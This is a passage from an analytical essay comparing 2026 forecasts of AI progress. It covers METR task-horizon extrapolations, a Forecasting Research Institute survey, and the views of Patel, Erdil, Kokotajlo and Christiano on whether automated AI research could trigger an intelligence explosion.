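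Wiblin also gives reasons to doubt that "a month of work" means a month for an experienced employee. The people METR timed were new to each task, and an employee who knew the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. If the horizon grows exponentially, correcting a tenfold overestimate delays the forecast date by a fixed 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% causes a similar delay. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% but only about three hours at 80%, a gap of at least 2.4 doublings, or 9 to 17 months.

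Another of Wiblin's examples extrapolates from a very short record. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 8,400% over five and a half months of 2026, and at that pace it would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028. Nobody believes this, because revenue has an obvious limit. Task lengths don't, so an equally unreliable extrapolation of them can look much more reasonable.

### The curves behind the 2026 forecasts

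The largest recent survey is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) in April and May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial AI system that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

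The year 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying through, the experts' answers give a chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the median over all cases is around 2057. (This is rough, because it combines the medians of separate questions.)

The panel's answers about METR's measure imply a curve, although the survey summary doesn't specify one. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is a doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run rate. The same group gave a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling after 2026 would have to take roughly two and a half to three years.

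That is a forecast of a sharp bend starting within months, the same mistake solar forecasters made year after year. Some experts may have been allowing for the chance that METR would run out of tasks to measure with, and separate medians need not describe any one person's view. But before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly what the experts expected at the end of the year.

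At the other extreme, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that growth will speed itself up. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The new date depends on automated research making many years of progress in one.

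Patel's main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI failed at four-digit addition, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Current systems are best at well-defined problems that reward persistence and wide knowledge. Patel argues that AI research consists largely of such problems, because a laboratory needs to know only whether a new method trains better models, not why.

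This is a good argument that AI will find many improvements. It is a weaker argument for a particular date, because AI research, unlike mathematics, needs chips for experiments. If the need for chips keeps r below the threshold of 1, automating the researchers would bring a burst of progress followed by slower progress.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds a similar view. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil attributes the difference to disagreement over whether the software feedback loop could run for many orders of magnitude before fizzling out.

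| Forecaster | Forecast | Curve assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Forecasting Research Institute | AGI: 80% by 2100, median 2050 if it comes | not stated; a slowdown after 2026 on METR's measure |
| Wiblin | fully automated AI research plausible by 2028, mid-2030s also possible | present trends, slower after about 2030 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field by 2030 | strong feedback from automated research |
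| Kokotajlo | over 50% for an explosion before 2029 | strong feedback more likely than not |
| Erdil | about 20% for an explosion before 2029; full automation around 2040 | strong feedback unlikely to last |

These forecasts are about different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. Full automation, for example, requires more than an AI that surpasses every expert.

Patel notes that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed their probabilities were not hugely different, although Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. This is to be expected when a forecast combines several curves. Suppose, ignoring the difference in definitions, that Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 counts towards full automation. Another 30% must then fall between 2029 and 2040 to make 2040 the median. If Erdil raised the chance of an explosion to 51%, the median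 would move to before 2029, even if the forecast for a world without an explosion stayed the same.

Erdil's forecast has already moved a long way. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil expected the full automation of remote work to take about another 30 years, until around 2055. Others give the fast curve a weight between these two. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, puts a one-in-three chance on superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. That is less than even odds, so his median falls in the slower part of the forecast and could still be many years away.
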